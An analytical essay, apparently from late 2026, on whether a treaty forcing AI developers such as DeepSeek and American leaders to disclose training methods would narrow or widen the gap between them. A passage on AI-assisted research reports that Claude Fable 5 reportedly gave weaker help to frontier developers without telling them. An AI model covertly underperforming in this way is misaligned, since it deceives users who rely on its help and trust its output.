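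Gains can also shrink as compute grows. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering out low-quality training data helped at small compute budgets but hurt performance at large ones. A developer short of chips could easily invent such methods, since it runs most of its experiments at a small scale.

### Methods that don't transfer completely

The result also depends on how portable the method is. Let s be its portability, from 0 to 1, and let the receiver gain a factor of m^s, where m is the method's multiplier. The receiver gets the full multiplier when s is 1, but a multiplier of 4 becomes 2 when s is 0.5.

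If the leader's methods transfer completely and the trailing side's have a portability of 0.5, then a is 2 and b is 3 in the original illustration. Mutual disclosure therefore narrows the gap from 7.5 to 5, even though the trailing side started with the better methods. The gap would widen only if the portability of the trailing side's methods exceeded about 0.79. If instead the trailing side's methods transfer completely and the leader's have a portability of 0.5, perhaps because they rely on chips that the trailing side can't buy, the gap widens to 17.

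DeepSeek's general ideas should transfer better than code that it tuned for the H800 or for Huawei's chips. A small model from AMD, an American chip company that competes with Nvidia, is a good test of this. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active, and which AMD trained entirely on its own chips. The model uses DeepSeek's latent attention, its mix of shared and specialized experts, its bias method for balancing the experts' workload, and GRPO. It even uses DeepSeek's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

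AMD addressed the communication problem differently from DeepSeek, by changing the connections between layers so that a chip can start on the next computation before all the experts' results have arrived. This increased training speed by 12.7%, and the model performed about as well as one with ordinary connections in a test on 200 billion tokens. AMD also trained with 16-bit numbers instead of adopting DeepSeek's 8-bit method. It could reuse the mathematical design on different hardware with little trouble, but it had to redo the engineering for particular chips.

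Even the general ideas needed extra work. The model got worse during a stage of post-training that teaches it to prefer the better of two answers. AMD found that the load-balancing methods were still reassigning tokens to different experts. The top expert changed for 54% of tokens with balancing on and 5% with it off. A developer that receives a method still has to discover problems like this, unless the disclosure also covers the inventor's practical experience.

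AMD tested its own additions, such as the new connections, against a model that already has DeepSeek's design, so its report doesn't show how much compute DeepSeek's methods saved. Measuring this directly would require training another model without that design.

### How long would the secret have lasted?

The illustration assumes that the leader never finds the method, but a leader with many researchers may discover it on its own. In that case, disclosure only shortens the time that the trailing side has the method to itself. If the leader would have needed 12 months to find the method and needs 3 to adopt it after disclosure, the trailing side loses 9 months of exclusive use. After the 12 months, the gap is the same with or without disclosure.

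American firms had apparently made some of DeepSeek's discoveries before DeepSeek published them, according to CSIS. DeepSeek lost no advantage over those firms by disclosing them, though doing so may have helped others.

More compute can also make rediscovery easier. Forethought points out that if a method's advantage grows with scale, a developer running large experiments is more likely to notice it. Someone who tried even a badly built Transformer at today's scale would immediately see that it was better than an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues similarly note that a method can look unremarkable or even harmful in small experiments and still be valuable in large ones. A trailing developer may therefore miss some of the best methods. This weakens the worry about disclosure, because the methods that would help the leader most are also the ones it is best placed to find by itself.

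Developers can adopt a method quickly when it solves a problem that many of them have. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) traces published reinforcement-learning methods into seven open-source training frameworks. A correction for small mismatches between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them reached a framework 17 days after publication. A second method, which makes training reuse the experts that the model chose while generating an answer, took 31 days. AMD used this second method in its model.

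These were exceptions. Of 1,598 general methods, only 37 (2.3%) reached any of the seven frameworks, and 7 are now in three or more. Methods from 2026 papers had less time to be adopted, but even for 2025 papers the share was only 4%. Most of the methods probably weren't worth adopting, though some good ones may have gone unnoticed. The leaders' private software could also contain methods that the open frameworks don't.

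Leaders might still use what a treaty disclosed, even though methods in published papers are rarely adopted. It is hard to tell from research papers which of thousands of methods still work in a large model, and a full account of how a successful developer trained its best model would answer much of that question. DeepSeek's history shows that success also draws attention to a developer's methods. It published latent attention with its V2 model in May 2024 and V3's design in December, but according to Raschka, V3's architecture attracted wide attention and adoption only after R1 came out in January 2025.

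After that the leaders reacted quickly. Nine days after R1's release, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that DeepSeek had "advances that we will hope to implement in our systems" (Fortune, 2025). His statement of intent is weak evidence of what Meta did next, but it shows that a large American company thought the methods were worth having.

### Who has adopted DeepSeek's methods?

Open-weight models provide the clearest record, since anyone can inspect their architecture. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* describes dozens of them. Several use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, an earlier relative of V4's compressed sparse attention.

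| Developer | Model | DeepSeek methods in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (China) | GLM-5, February 2026 | Latent and sparse attention |
| Mistral (France) | A 119-billion-parameter model, March 2026 | Latent attention |
| AMD (US) | Instella-MoE, July 2026 | Latent attention, expert design, load balancing, GRPO |
| Mistral (France) | A trillion-parameter model, October 2026 | Latent attention and a modified form of sparse attention |
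| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Latent and sparse attention |
| Baidu (China) | ERNIE 5.5 Flash, November 2026 | Latent, sparse and heavily compressed attention; constrained residual connections |

Baidu's model came out a little over six months after V4 and uses V4's heavily compressed attention in most of its layers. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in late July and those of K3.1 Pro a little over three months later, on 4 November. K3.1 Pro uses sparse attention in the 24 layers that previously used ordinary latent attention. Moonshot made this change during post-training, so a developer can sometimes adopt a new architecture without repeating the most expensive part of training.

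Most visible adopters of DeepSeek's attention designs are Chinese. Large American developers of open-weight models, including Google and Thinking Machines, have generally chosen other designs. Meta's 816-billion-parameter model of October 2026 is a mixture of experts, but it has no shared expert and uses neither DeepSeek's latent attention nor its sparse attention. If Meta did implement DeepSeek's advances, as Zuckerberg hoped, they are not obvious from the model's architecture. They could be in its training software or reinforcement learning, which an architecture diagram wouldn't show.

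Meta did switch to a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, for Llama 4 in 2025. Llama 3.1 had used all its parameters on every token. But the design is much older than DeepSeek, and Meta could have been planning the switch before V3 came out.

A rival might also not need DeepSeek's methods if it has solved much the same problem in a different way, as Nvidia has. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, replaces most attention layers with a design that keeps a fixed-size summary. By Raschka's figures, its cache grows by 12 kibibytes per token, compared with 9.6 for V4-Pro's main cache. A developer that already has a good substitute would gain far less than the full multiplier from the disclosure of latent attention.

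The gallery doesn't show what happened at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's main Gemini team, the leaders whose gains matter most to the argument, because they don't publish the architecture of their best models. CSIS reports that American firms were already applying DeepSeek's innovations in early 2025 and that university researchers had reproduced some of its results. This is good evidence that the methods work outside DeepSeek, but it doesn't show how much compute the leaders saved, which is needed to calculate a for DeepSeek's methods.

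### Methods can be copied, but chips can't

In the CSIS paper, Gregory Allen argues that DeepSeek's discoveries could benefit American firms more than Chinese ones. DeepSeek has described nearly all its methods in detail, so American firms can use them on their much larger stocks of chips and offer better AI to more customers. DeepSeek can't copy those chips, because China lacks extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits. Allen expects this to hold back Huawei and its chip manufacturer, SMIC, for many years.

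The argument that the leader gains more is stronger for serving customers than for building better models. The number of requests a developer can handle rises in proportion to its chips, not with their logarithm. If a method halves the compute needed to run a model, a leader with ten times the hardware can serve ten times as many additional requests as the trailing developer. But the trailing developer's capacity also doubles, so its share of total capacity stays the same unless only the leader gains from the disclosure.

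Allen also observes that cheaper AI didn't reduce the demand for chips. After R1 came out, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in 2025, nearly 50% more than the year before. They were probably going to spend more anyway, so the increase doesn't prove that DeepSeek's methods made their chips more valuable. But it fits Amodei's view that companies use savings to build better models.

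His point about copying has more force over time. In the illustration, mutual disclosure takes the ratio to 10 because that is the hardware ratio. If the leader later has 20 times as much compute, the same exchange takes it to 20. A trailing developer that expects to fall further behind in hardware has good reason to protect any methods that only it has. If Huawei catches up, those methods matter less to the developer's position.

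But easy copying also hurts the leader. In the same paper, Allen worries that AI could come to resemble the drug industry, where companies spend enormous sums on research and competitors can then reproduce the results cheaply. In such an industry, the company that spends the most on research has the most to lose from disclosure. If methods are as easy to copy as Allen thinks, mutual disclosure favours the side with less worth copying.

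## What would the leader lose by disclosing its own methods?

The leader may have more worth copying than the trailing developer. DeepSeek has already published most of its methods, so it could lose only what it has held back, such as its data mixtures and its record of failed experiments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't even publish the architecture of their best models. If both sides revealed everything, DeepSeek would probably learn more than the leader would.

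In the earlier example with private multipliers of 6 for the leader and 2 for the trailing side, mutual disclosure cut the ratio of effective compute from 30 to 10, which would shorten the leader's lead by about five months. But people who follow the industry closely disagree about whether the leaders have secrets that valuable.

### Why methods are hard to keep secret

The leaders behave as if they have something to protect. In a February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic redacted passages that would have revealed commercially sensitive information, though it planned to show them to some outside reviewers.

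*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines the insights to be protected as novel techniques, methods or pieces of design know-how that materially improve an AI model's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. Some insights, such as new architectures and ways of cleaning data, concern training. Others improve a model after its main training or make it cheaper to run. The definition covers both the ideas and the code that implements them, but not trained parameters (weights), raw data or general knowledge that is already public.

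A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but an insight is spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of everyone who works with it, and it may be very short. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the Transformer's attention mechanism as an example of an enormously valuable idea that could leak in a casual conversation at a party. They find no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. A leader could therefore give away an important method in a few lines of a report to a rival.

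The RAND team consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal insights. The experts worried most about people, including staff who say too much at conferences or take what they know to a new employer. The main defence is to divide knowledge among groups of employees, which makes research harder. The report illustrates this with an imaginary researcher who prepares training data and wants to know how a colleague's training recipe responds to it. At the third of five security levels, she gets only an edited summary. At the fifth, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and the summary reaches her on a storage device that someone carries from one secure building to another. A leader that disclosed its methods would no longer have to restrict its own researchers in this way.

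Stolen weights give a thief one ready-to-use model, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains from then on, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "generative advantage". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made language models much better at following instructions. A rival that had learned the technique before publication could have made all its later models more useful, provided it had enough chips, data and engineers to train them.

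The report warns that leaks could save an adversary years of work, but it does not estimate the value of any particular theft. Its examples of insights come from published papers, so they don't show what the leaders know today. Only one of the 20 experts had a background in AI research. The report is good evidence that secrets are hard to keep, but much weaker evidence that current secrets are valuable.

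### Are the secrets worth a hundredfold cluster?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did give figures. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more within a few years than a cluster 10 or 100 times as large. He started from the trend that better algorithms improve compute efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of 3.2. A developer whose methods are t years ahead then has a private multiplier of

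m = 10^(t/2)

A factor of 10 therefore requires a two-year lead in methods, and a factor of 100 requires a four-year lead. Aschenbrenner expected American developers to be "years ahead" by default if they could keep their secrets. He argued that until about 2022 everyone had known the basic recipe, which was to train ever larger Transformers on internet text. But the leaders had since stopped publishing, and developers would soon run short of text. The methods that replaced this recipe, probably some combination of reinforcement learning and artificial training data, would belong to a few American companies. He thought export controls had raised the cost of compute for Chinese developers perhaps threefold, so by his figures the secrets were worth far more than the controls.

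He also predicted that the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved greatly.

Open-weight models have stayed months behind the leading models, not several years. Epoch AI at one point put their average lag at three months, and its figure for 2026 is four. Aschenbrenner had expected leading companies' models to pull far ahead of open ones. He was right that reinforcement learning would matter, but DeepSeek released R1 and published its method only four months after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024.

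Competitors could have developed reasoning models without spying, although Aschenbrenner could reply that the secrets leaked, as he had warned. Epoch AI points out that several developers followed o1 within months, and suggests that seeing a breakthrough can be enough to make others put serious effort into repeating it. It gives a similar example from biology, where a small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. If competitors can work out a secret soon after seeing the product, the owner loses only a few months of exclusive use by disclosing it.

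### The case that leaders have few secrets

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tries to estimate how much insiders know that he doesn't. He guesses that the information from a job at a leading developer would be about as useful to him as seeing now everything he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months. The employees he asked gave similar answers.

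At Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, methods 2.5 months ahead would make training only 1.3 times as efficient. But Shlegeris was asking how useful the information is for making AI safe, and he doubts that most technical secrets matter much for safety. A method that halved the cost of training would be very valuable to DeepSeek but would hardly affect his answer.

Open-weight models are not far behind the leaders' models, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. Shlegeris argues that the lag should be longer if the leaders also had much better methods. He does list some important past secrets. OpenAI kept its work on reasoning models quiet for ten months before releasing o1, and Anthropic and OpenAI knew how to balance model size against the amount of training text before Google DeepMind published the result. But he suspects there are fewer such secrets now.

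The argument has a weakness that Shlegeris concedes in a footnote. Open-weight developers probably used a lot of distillation, so their models can be close to the leaders' even if their methods are not. We can work out how much difference this makes. Let H be the leader's advantage in physical compute, G its advantage in effective compute as implied by the lag, and D the factor that the trailing side gains from distillation. Then

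m_L / m_T = G × D / H

where m_L and m_T are the private multipliers of the leader and the trailing side. With H = 10 and effective compute growing 13.8-fold a year, the ratio is:

| Lag | No distillation | Distillation worth 2 | Worth 4 | Worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.24 | 0.48 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 9 months | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 11 |

If the ratio is above 1, the leader has the better private methods and mutual disclosure narrows the gap. Assuming no distillation, a four-month lag again implies that the trailing side's methods are about four times as good as the leader's, which is hard to believe given how much DeepSeek publishes.

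Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by "several times" without closing it, which suggests using the column for a factor of 4. The right row is harder to choose because estimates of the lag vary. Epoch's average for 2026 is four months, but the lag is about nine months on tests with private questions. *How far behind are open models?* argues that the gap in real work is probably longer still, because the leaders have more business customers to learn from and focus less on benchmarks. In May 2026, Dario Amodei put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. But Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks.

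A ratio between 1 and 3 therefore seems most likely. This is a little lower than the estimate from the regression by Mertens and colleagues, which found OpenAI about four times as efficient as DeepSeek. Aschenbrenner's factor of 10 appears only in the bottom right corner of the table, where the lag is a year and distillation contributes a factor of 8.

If the ratio is 1, mutual disclosure does not change the gap. If it is 2.9, full disclosure by both sides cuts a nine-month lead to about four months, assuming the methods transfer completely and distillation continues as before. In that case, the leader would lose more than the trailing developer.

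Some of the leader's loss would be to other leading companies. According to Shlegeris, there is little that the leading companies all know but the public doesn't, so each company's secrets are mostly its own. If OpenAI had to publish its methods, Anthropic and Google could immediately use them on very large clusters. A leader might reasonably fear this more than anything DeepSeek could do with the same information. Disclosing the methods only to one foreign rival would avoid this problem, at least until that rival published them.

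### Could a developer with few chips use the leader's methods?

The leader loses little by revealing a method that the trailing developer can't use. Software that coordinates a hundred thousand chips does little for a developer with a tenth as many, and some training methods help much more at large scale. Techniques for improving a finished model are easier to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out fine-tuning, prompting and software that lets a model use tools, which even small teams can apply to models they didn't train.

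How badly would the leader's methods have to transfer before disclosure favoured the leader? In the example with private multipliers of 6 and 2, suppose that the trailing side's methods transfer completely while the leader's have portability s. The new ratio is

30 × 2 / 6^s

and the gap widens only if 6^s is less than 2, which means s below about 0.39. The leader could therefore lose most of its methods' value in the transfer and still give away more than it received. But the margin shrinks as the private multipliers get closer. If they are 3 and 2, the limit rises to 0.63, and a modest difference in portability is enough to make the trailing side the loser.

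The leader's test results could be worth as much as its methods. METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI models, explains in a July 2026 study that developers may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before they know whether a new pretraining method works on a large model. A leader that disclosed which methods had passed and which had failed would spare the trailing developer that expense. For example, the trailing developer might use 80% of its research compute for experiments and 20% for final training runs. If the leader's results made a quarter of those experiments unnecessary, the developer could double the compute in its final runs. The leader would save a smaller share of its own experiments by learning what had failed for the trailing developer, because a developer with few chips has tried less.

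This benefit depends on very thorough disclosure. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so what they pick up informally from the leaders evidently doesn't replace their own research. Epoch adds that even with a complete recipe, a developer would need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the leader would keep improving.

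Disclosing a full experimental record would therefore shift more of the loss to the leader. An agreement that covered only a description of the finished training run would exclude most of these savings.

### Is AI-assisted research creating new secrets?

The comparison so far treats the leaders' private methods as a fixed stock, but in 2026 the leaders began using AI to develop more of them. By mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median researcher used over $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's public prices, and a tenth of researchers used over $7,000. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, though OpenAI notes that its supply of compute had grown too.

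Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added in May. In a regular test, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. Its average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Claude was much weaker at choosing which problems to work on. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had quadrupled their output, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

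Higher output per person need not speed up progress by the same amount, because experiments still take chips and time. In its June assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. By August the company said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

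Even a smaller acceleration would add up if the results stayed secret. Suppose better methods normally triple efficiency every year, and AI makes the leader's research 1.5 times as fast. If progress speeds up in proportion to research, the leader's methods improve by a factor of 3^1.5, or about 5.2, in a year. Its private multiplier over a developer that gets no help from AI then grows by a factor of about 1.7 a year. If the leader's research were twice as fast, the multiplier would triple every year, and a leader that started level with the other developer would reach Aschenbrenner's factor of 10 in about two years.

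Trailing developers use AI too, so the real difference must be smaller. If AI made their research 1.3 times as fast, the leader's multiplier would grow by a factor of only about 1.25 a year. But trailing developers have to run their agents on the same scarce chips they need for experiments, and they have only partial access to the best American models. Anthropic blocks requests to Claude Fable 5 for help with frontier language-model development, such as building infrastructure for very large training runs. It says it wants to avoid speeding up developers that may lack adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable originally gave such users less effective help without telling them, and that Anthropic made the restriction visible after criticism.

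Independent measurements from mid-2026 show a smaller effect. METR gave AI agents a public challenge in which they had to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each further 1% of improvement. The best agents achieved more than people for the same money only on budgets up to about $3,000. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. However, the agents worked alone, and the best ones used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are now well behind the frontier.

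METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no clear acceleration in progress on seven public optimization problems, including this one. Over the same period, people were finding software vulnerabilities much faster. One possible explanation is that AI companies find better algorithms and keep them private. Outsiders can't check this, because the public record would look the same if there were no such discoveries. The discoveries that companies have announced are useful but modest. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve cut the training time of a Gemini model by 1%, and OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol ran a training process that made generating text over 15% more efficient.

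The leaders also have models that are better for research than the ones they sell. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic uses heavily for coding and generating data but doesn't plan to release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could replace Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, so the test doesn't track general ability very closely. Anthropic says it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release.

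If models like this one come to find most new methods, the terms of disclosure will matter even more. Suppose an agreement made both sides reveal their methods once. The leader would keep the model that had found its methods and could soon replace them with new secret ones. A trailing developer with fewer chips and weaker research models would take longer to recover, so it would lose more in the long run, even if it had learned more from the exchange itself. If disclosure were continuous, the leader would have to hand over each new method as its models found it, and it would lose more for as long as the trailing developer could use what it received.

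## Why does DeepSeek publish its methods, and what does China now want to restrict?

DeepSeek is the standard example of a developer that makes up for weak hardware with better methods, yet it has voluntarily published most of those methods. This counts against the argument that disclosure hurts the weaker side more, because if DeepSeek depended on its methods to keep up with rivals that have more chips, it had good reason to keep them secret. Perhaps the methods were worth little as secrets, or perhaps DeepSeek got something more valuable in return for publishing them. In the second case, disclosure under a treaty could take away that benefit and leave DeepSeek with only the losses.

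### What Liang Wenfeng said

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained why the company publishes its methods in a July 2024 interview with Waves, a publication of the Chinese business site 36Kr, soon after the release of DeepSeek's V2 model and five months before V3. Liang said that when a technology changes quickly, secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage, and that even OpenAI's decision to keep its models closed couldn't stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff, who build up know-how as they work and can develop the next method. He also thought that the company lost nothing by publishing, and that researchers take pride in seeing others follow their work.

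Another remark in the interview makes this account more believable, even though founders tend to describe their companies' choices in flattering terms. Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones, with a factor of two from weaker model design and training and another factor of two from getting less out of their data. A developer that believes it is this far behind will expect the leaders to learn little from its papers. Mertens and colleagues' regression later gave about the same ratio between OpenAI and DeepSeek.

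The estimate can't explain why DeepSeek published V4's design in April 2026. American firms had adapted methods from V3 and R1 within months, so by early 2025 DeepSeek could see that its papers were useful to companies with far more chips. To publish anyway, it must have expected any single method to give it only a short lead, or thought the benefits of publishing outweighed the loss.

### Researchers who want to publish

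One of those benefits is recruitment. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, and permission to publish can make up for some of the difference. Good evidence for this comes from biology. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), by the economist Scott Stern, compared the job offers that individual biologists had received at the same time and found that employers that let scientists publish offered lower pay. Because Stern compared offers to the same person, differences in ability can't explain the result. The biologists were in the United States in the 1990s, though, so the effect on Chinese AI researchers could be larger or smaller.

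Publishing also shows competitors whom to hire. Luo Fuli, who helped develop V2, now works on AI models at Xiaomi. Liang says DeepSeek relies more on its staff than on its secrets. If he is right, the company has a lot to lose when competitors hire its staff.

### Improvements from outside

A developer that publishes its methods can benefit when its nearest competitors also publish. Moonshot based the architecture of its Kimi K2 model closely on that of DeepSeek's V3. Moonshot's researchers also worked out how to use the Muon optimizer in large models and published the result, and DeepSeek then used Muon in V4. Moonshot might have published this work even if DeepSeek had kept V3 secret, so the example doesn't prove that DeepSeek benefited from its own openness.

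Publishing benefits China as a whole more than any one company. Suppose five developers would each use 10 units of compute to find out whether a new method works. If the first one publishes its result, the other four save 40 units between them, which matters a great deal where chips are scarce. But the company that ran the experiment has helped its closest competitors. Baidu, Moonshot and Zhipu have all adopted DeepSeek's attention methods, and they compete with DeepSeek for customers and researchers.

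A company and its government can reasonably disagree about publishing the company's methods. The government gains if the savings for Chinese developers are worth more than what foreign rivals learn. The company must also consider the advantage it loses to other Chinese developers.

### Users and prices

Open-weight models also help a developer short of chips reach more users. When a foreign company downloads DeepSeek's parameters, it runs the model on its own hardware instead of DeepSeek's, and its data stays out of China. Wu (2026), in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, reports for the state news agency Xinhua that more and more foreign AI companies are using Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek earns nothing directly from most of this use, but it gains a reputation, and outside programmers adapt their software to its models.

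This explains DeepSeek's release of its parameters better than it explains the detailed reports. Users can run the model with the parameters and enough code, without knowing how DeepSeek balanced its experts or kept 8-bit training stable. DeepSeek gives up little by also describing the architecture, because the released model already reveals most of it.

Cheap models may put pressure on the leader's prices. When DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024, it charged so little that it set off a price war in China, and Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97%. Liang said this surprised him and DeepSeek had simply set its price a little above its costs. Chinese developers were still competing aggressively on price in June 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*). If open models force the leader to charge less, the leader has less money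 for chips, which would help DeepSeek more than a secret method might.

There is little sign of this happening on a large scale. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, so cheap Chinese models evidently haven't cut off its funds. OpenAI did release open-weight language models in August 2025, its first since GPT-2, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. DeepSeek probably contributed to that decision, but OpenAI kept its best models closed.

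### What DeepSeek keeps to itself

DeepSeek's reports describe designs that others could work out from the parameters anyway, but leave out the data mixtures and most failed experiments, which a competitor would find hardest to reconstruct. This fits Liang's remark about know-how. The argument about disclosure may therefore still apply to DeepSeek, but to a smaller secret than people usually have in mind.

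A voluntary release can also reveal more than the developer intended. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) analyzes the published parameters of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. The researchers recovered traces of the parameters' starting values, then searched for the chips and settings that would reproduce them. Six models released since April 2026 matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from export to China. For V4-Flash and Kimi K3, the researchers confirmed the match on actual Blackwell chips.

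The result shows what kind of chip produced the starting values. It seems likely that the same chips did the rest of the training, but the result doesn't prove it. DeepSeek's report on V4 doesn't mention how many chips it trained on, so the parameters gave outsiders a clue about the hardware that was missing from the report. The match also makes it more likely that undeclared hardware accounts for some of DeepSeek's apparent efficiency.

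### Publishing to slow down a leader

A trailing company also has a strategic reason to publish, which lawyers and economists have studied in patent races. *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System* (2000), by Lichtman, Baker and Kraus, starts from the rule that an invention can be patented only if it is new and not an obvious step beyond the prior art, meaning everything already public. Any company can add to the prior art by publishing, so a company that is losing the race can publish its partial results to keep the leader's invention from counting as a big enough advance. The leader then has to do more research, which gives the trailing company more time to catch up. Baker and Mezzetti modeled this formally in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* (2005), and in their model public disclosure prolongs the race.

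A made-up example shows why this can work. Suppose a patent goes to the first company to get 10 steps beyond public knowledge. The leader has taken 8 steps and the trailing company 5, and each is equally likely to take the next one. The trailing company publishes its 5 steps, so a patent now requires 15 steps.

| | Steps the leader still needs | Steps the trailing company still needs | Trailing company's chance of winning |
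|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 2 | 5 | 11% |
| After publication | 7 | 10 | 23% |

Publication doubles the trailing company's chance of winning because a lead of three steps matters less in a longer race. The leader learns nothing from the paper, since it has already taken those five steps. Both companies have more work to do, so the trailing company should publish only if the better chance is worth the extra research.

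This reasoning assumes that the leader needs a patent, but AI developers mostly protect their methods with secrecy. Patents are a weak defence partly because a company can hardly tell what methods a competitor uses in training. Google patented the Transformer, and its competitors still built their businesses on it. If the leader doesn't need a patent, publication can't raise the standard it has to meet. In the example, the leader would still be 2 steps from the finish after reading the paper, and the trailing company's chance would still be 11%. If the paper contained a step that the leader had missed, that chance would fall.

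Publishing can still hurt a leader if the trailing developer happens to find the same secret. American firms had already found some of DeepSeek's innovations, according to CSIS, and DeepSeek's papers ended the advantage those firms had over everyone else. But a trailing developer usually can't know in advance whether the leader has the method, and publishing it also helps the developer's other competitors. Liang didn't mention slowing down the leaders as a motive, and it probably wasn't an important one.

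### Choosing to disclose and having to disclose

DeepSeek decides what to publish and when. It described latent attention when it released V2, but it published its method of balancing the experts' workload in August 2024, about four months before V3 came out. It could have waited longer in either case. A treaty would set what DeepSeek had to disclose and when, and might well include the data recipes and failed experiments it now withholds.

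Let B be the benefit of publishing something, such as easier recruitment, and L the loss from letting rivals use it. A developer acting freely publishes only when B is greater than L. Suppose B is 5 and L is 2 for an architecture, and B is 2 and L is 6 for a data recipe.

- If the developer can choose, it publishes only the architecture and gains 3.
- If a treaty makes it publish both, it loses 1 overall.
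- If it has to show both to a rival in private, it gets no fame or new users in return and loses 8.

Disclosing methods to an inspector who keeps them secret would bring none of the benefits of publishing them and would avoid most of the losses. DeepSeek's record shows that a trailing developer can benefit from publishing some of its methods, but not that it would lose little by disclosing the rest, because DeepSeek has presumably published the methods it had least to lose by sharing.

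### Closed models and talks with the government

Other Chinese developers have been less open than DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* that Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the parameters, and said it rivals OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in performance. Alibaba has released many smaller Qwen models openly, but it also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. It sells access to its models through its own cloud business and would lose customers if competitors could host the best ones. Its decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed is therefore weak evidence of government pressure.

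Chinese officials had nevertheless been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The Ministry of Commerce was leading the discussions, and the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Officials had not made a decision by late July.

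AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that the ministry's talks involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu and covered even unreleased models. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the talks also covered training data and chip designs.

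In the same month, the state planning agency and other departments published an action plan for international cooperation on AI. One of its aims was to share China's open-source ecosystem, according to Beijing News' *从追赶到“摸高”，中国大模型的AGI征途* (2026). Chinese policy evidently aimed both to share AI work and to restrict it.

### The draft catalogue of October 2026

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. Companies may never export prohibited technologies and need official permission to export restricted ones, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its translation of the previous catalogue.

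China's proposed bans cover AI methods for generating malicious code. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that they also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents built for settings such as national defence.

The restricted list matters more for training efficiency. The draft's annex gives three thresholds for large models, and meeting any one of them is enough:

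- 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute
- 2 trillion parameters
- a place among the top ten models in the world

The AI items also cover methods for training models and for running them more efficiently. DeepSeek has used this kind of knowledge to make up for its shortage of chips.

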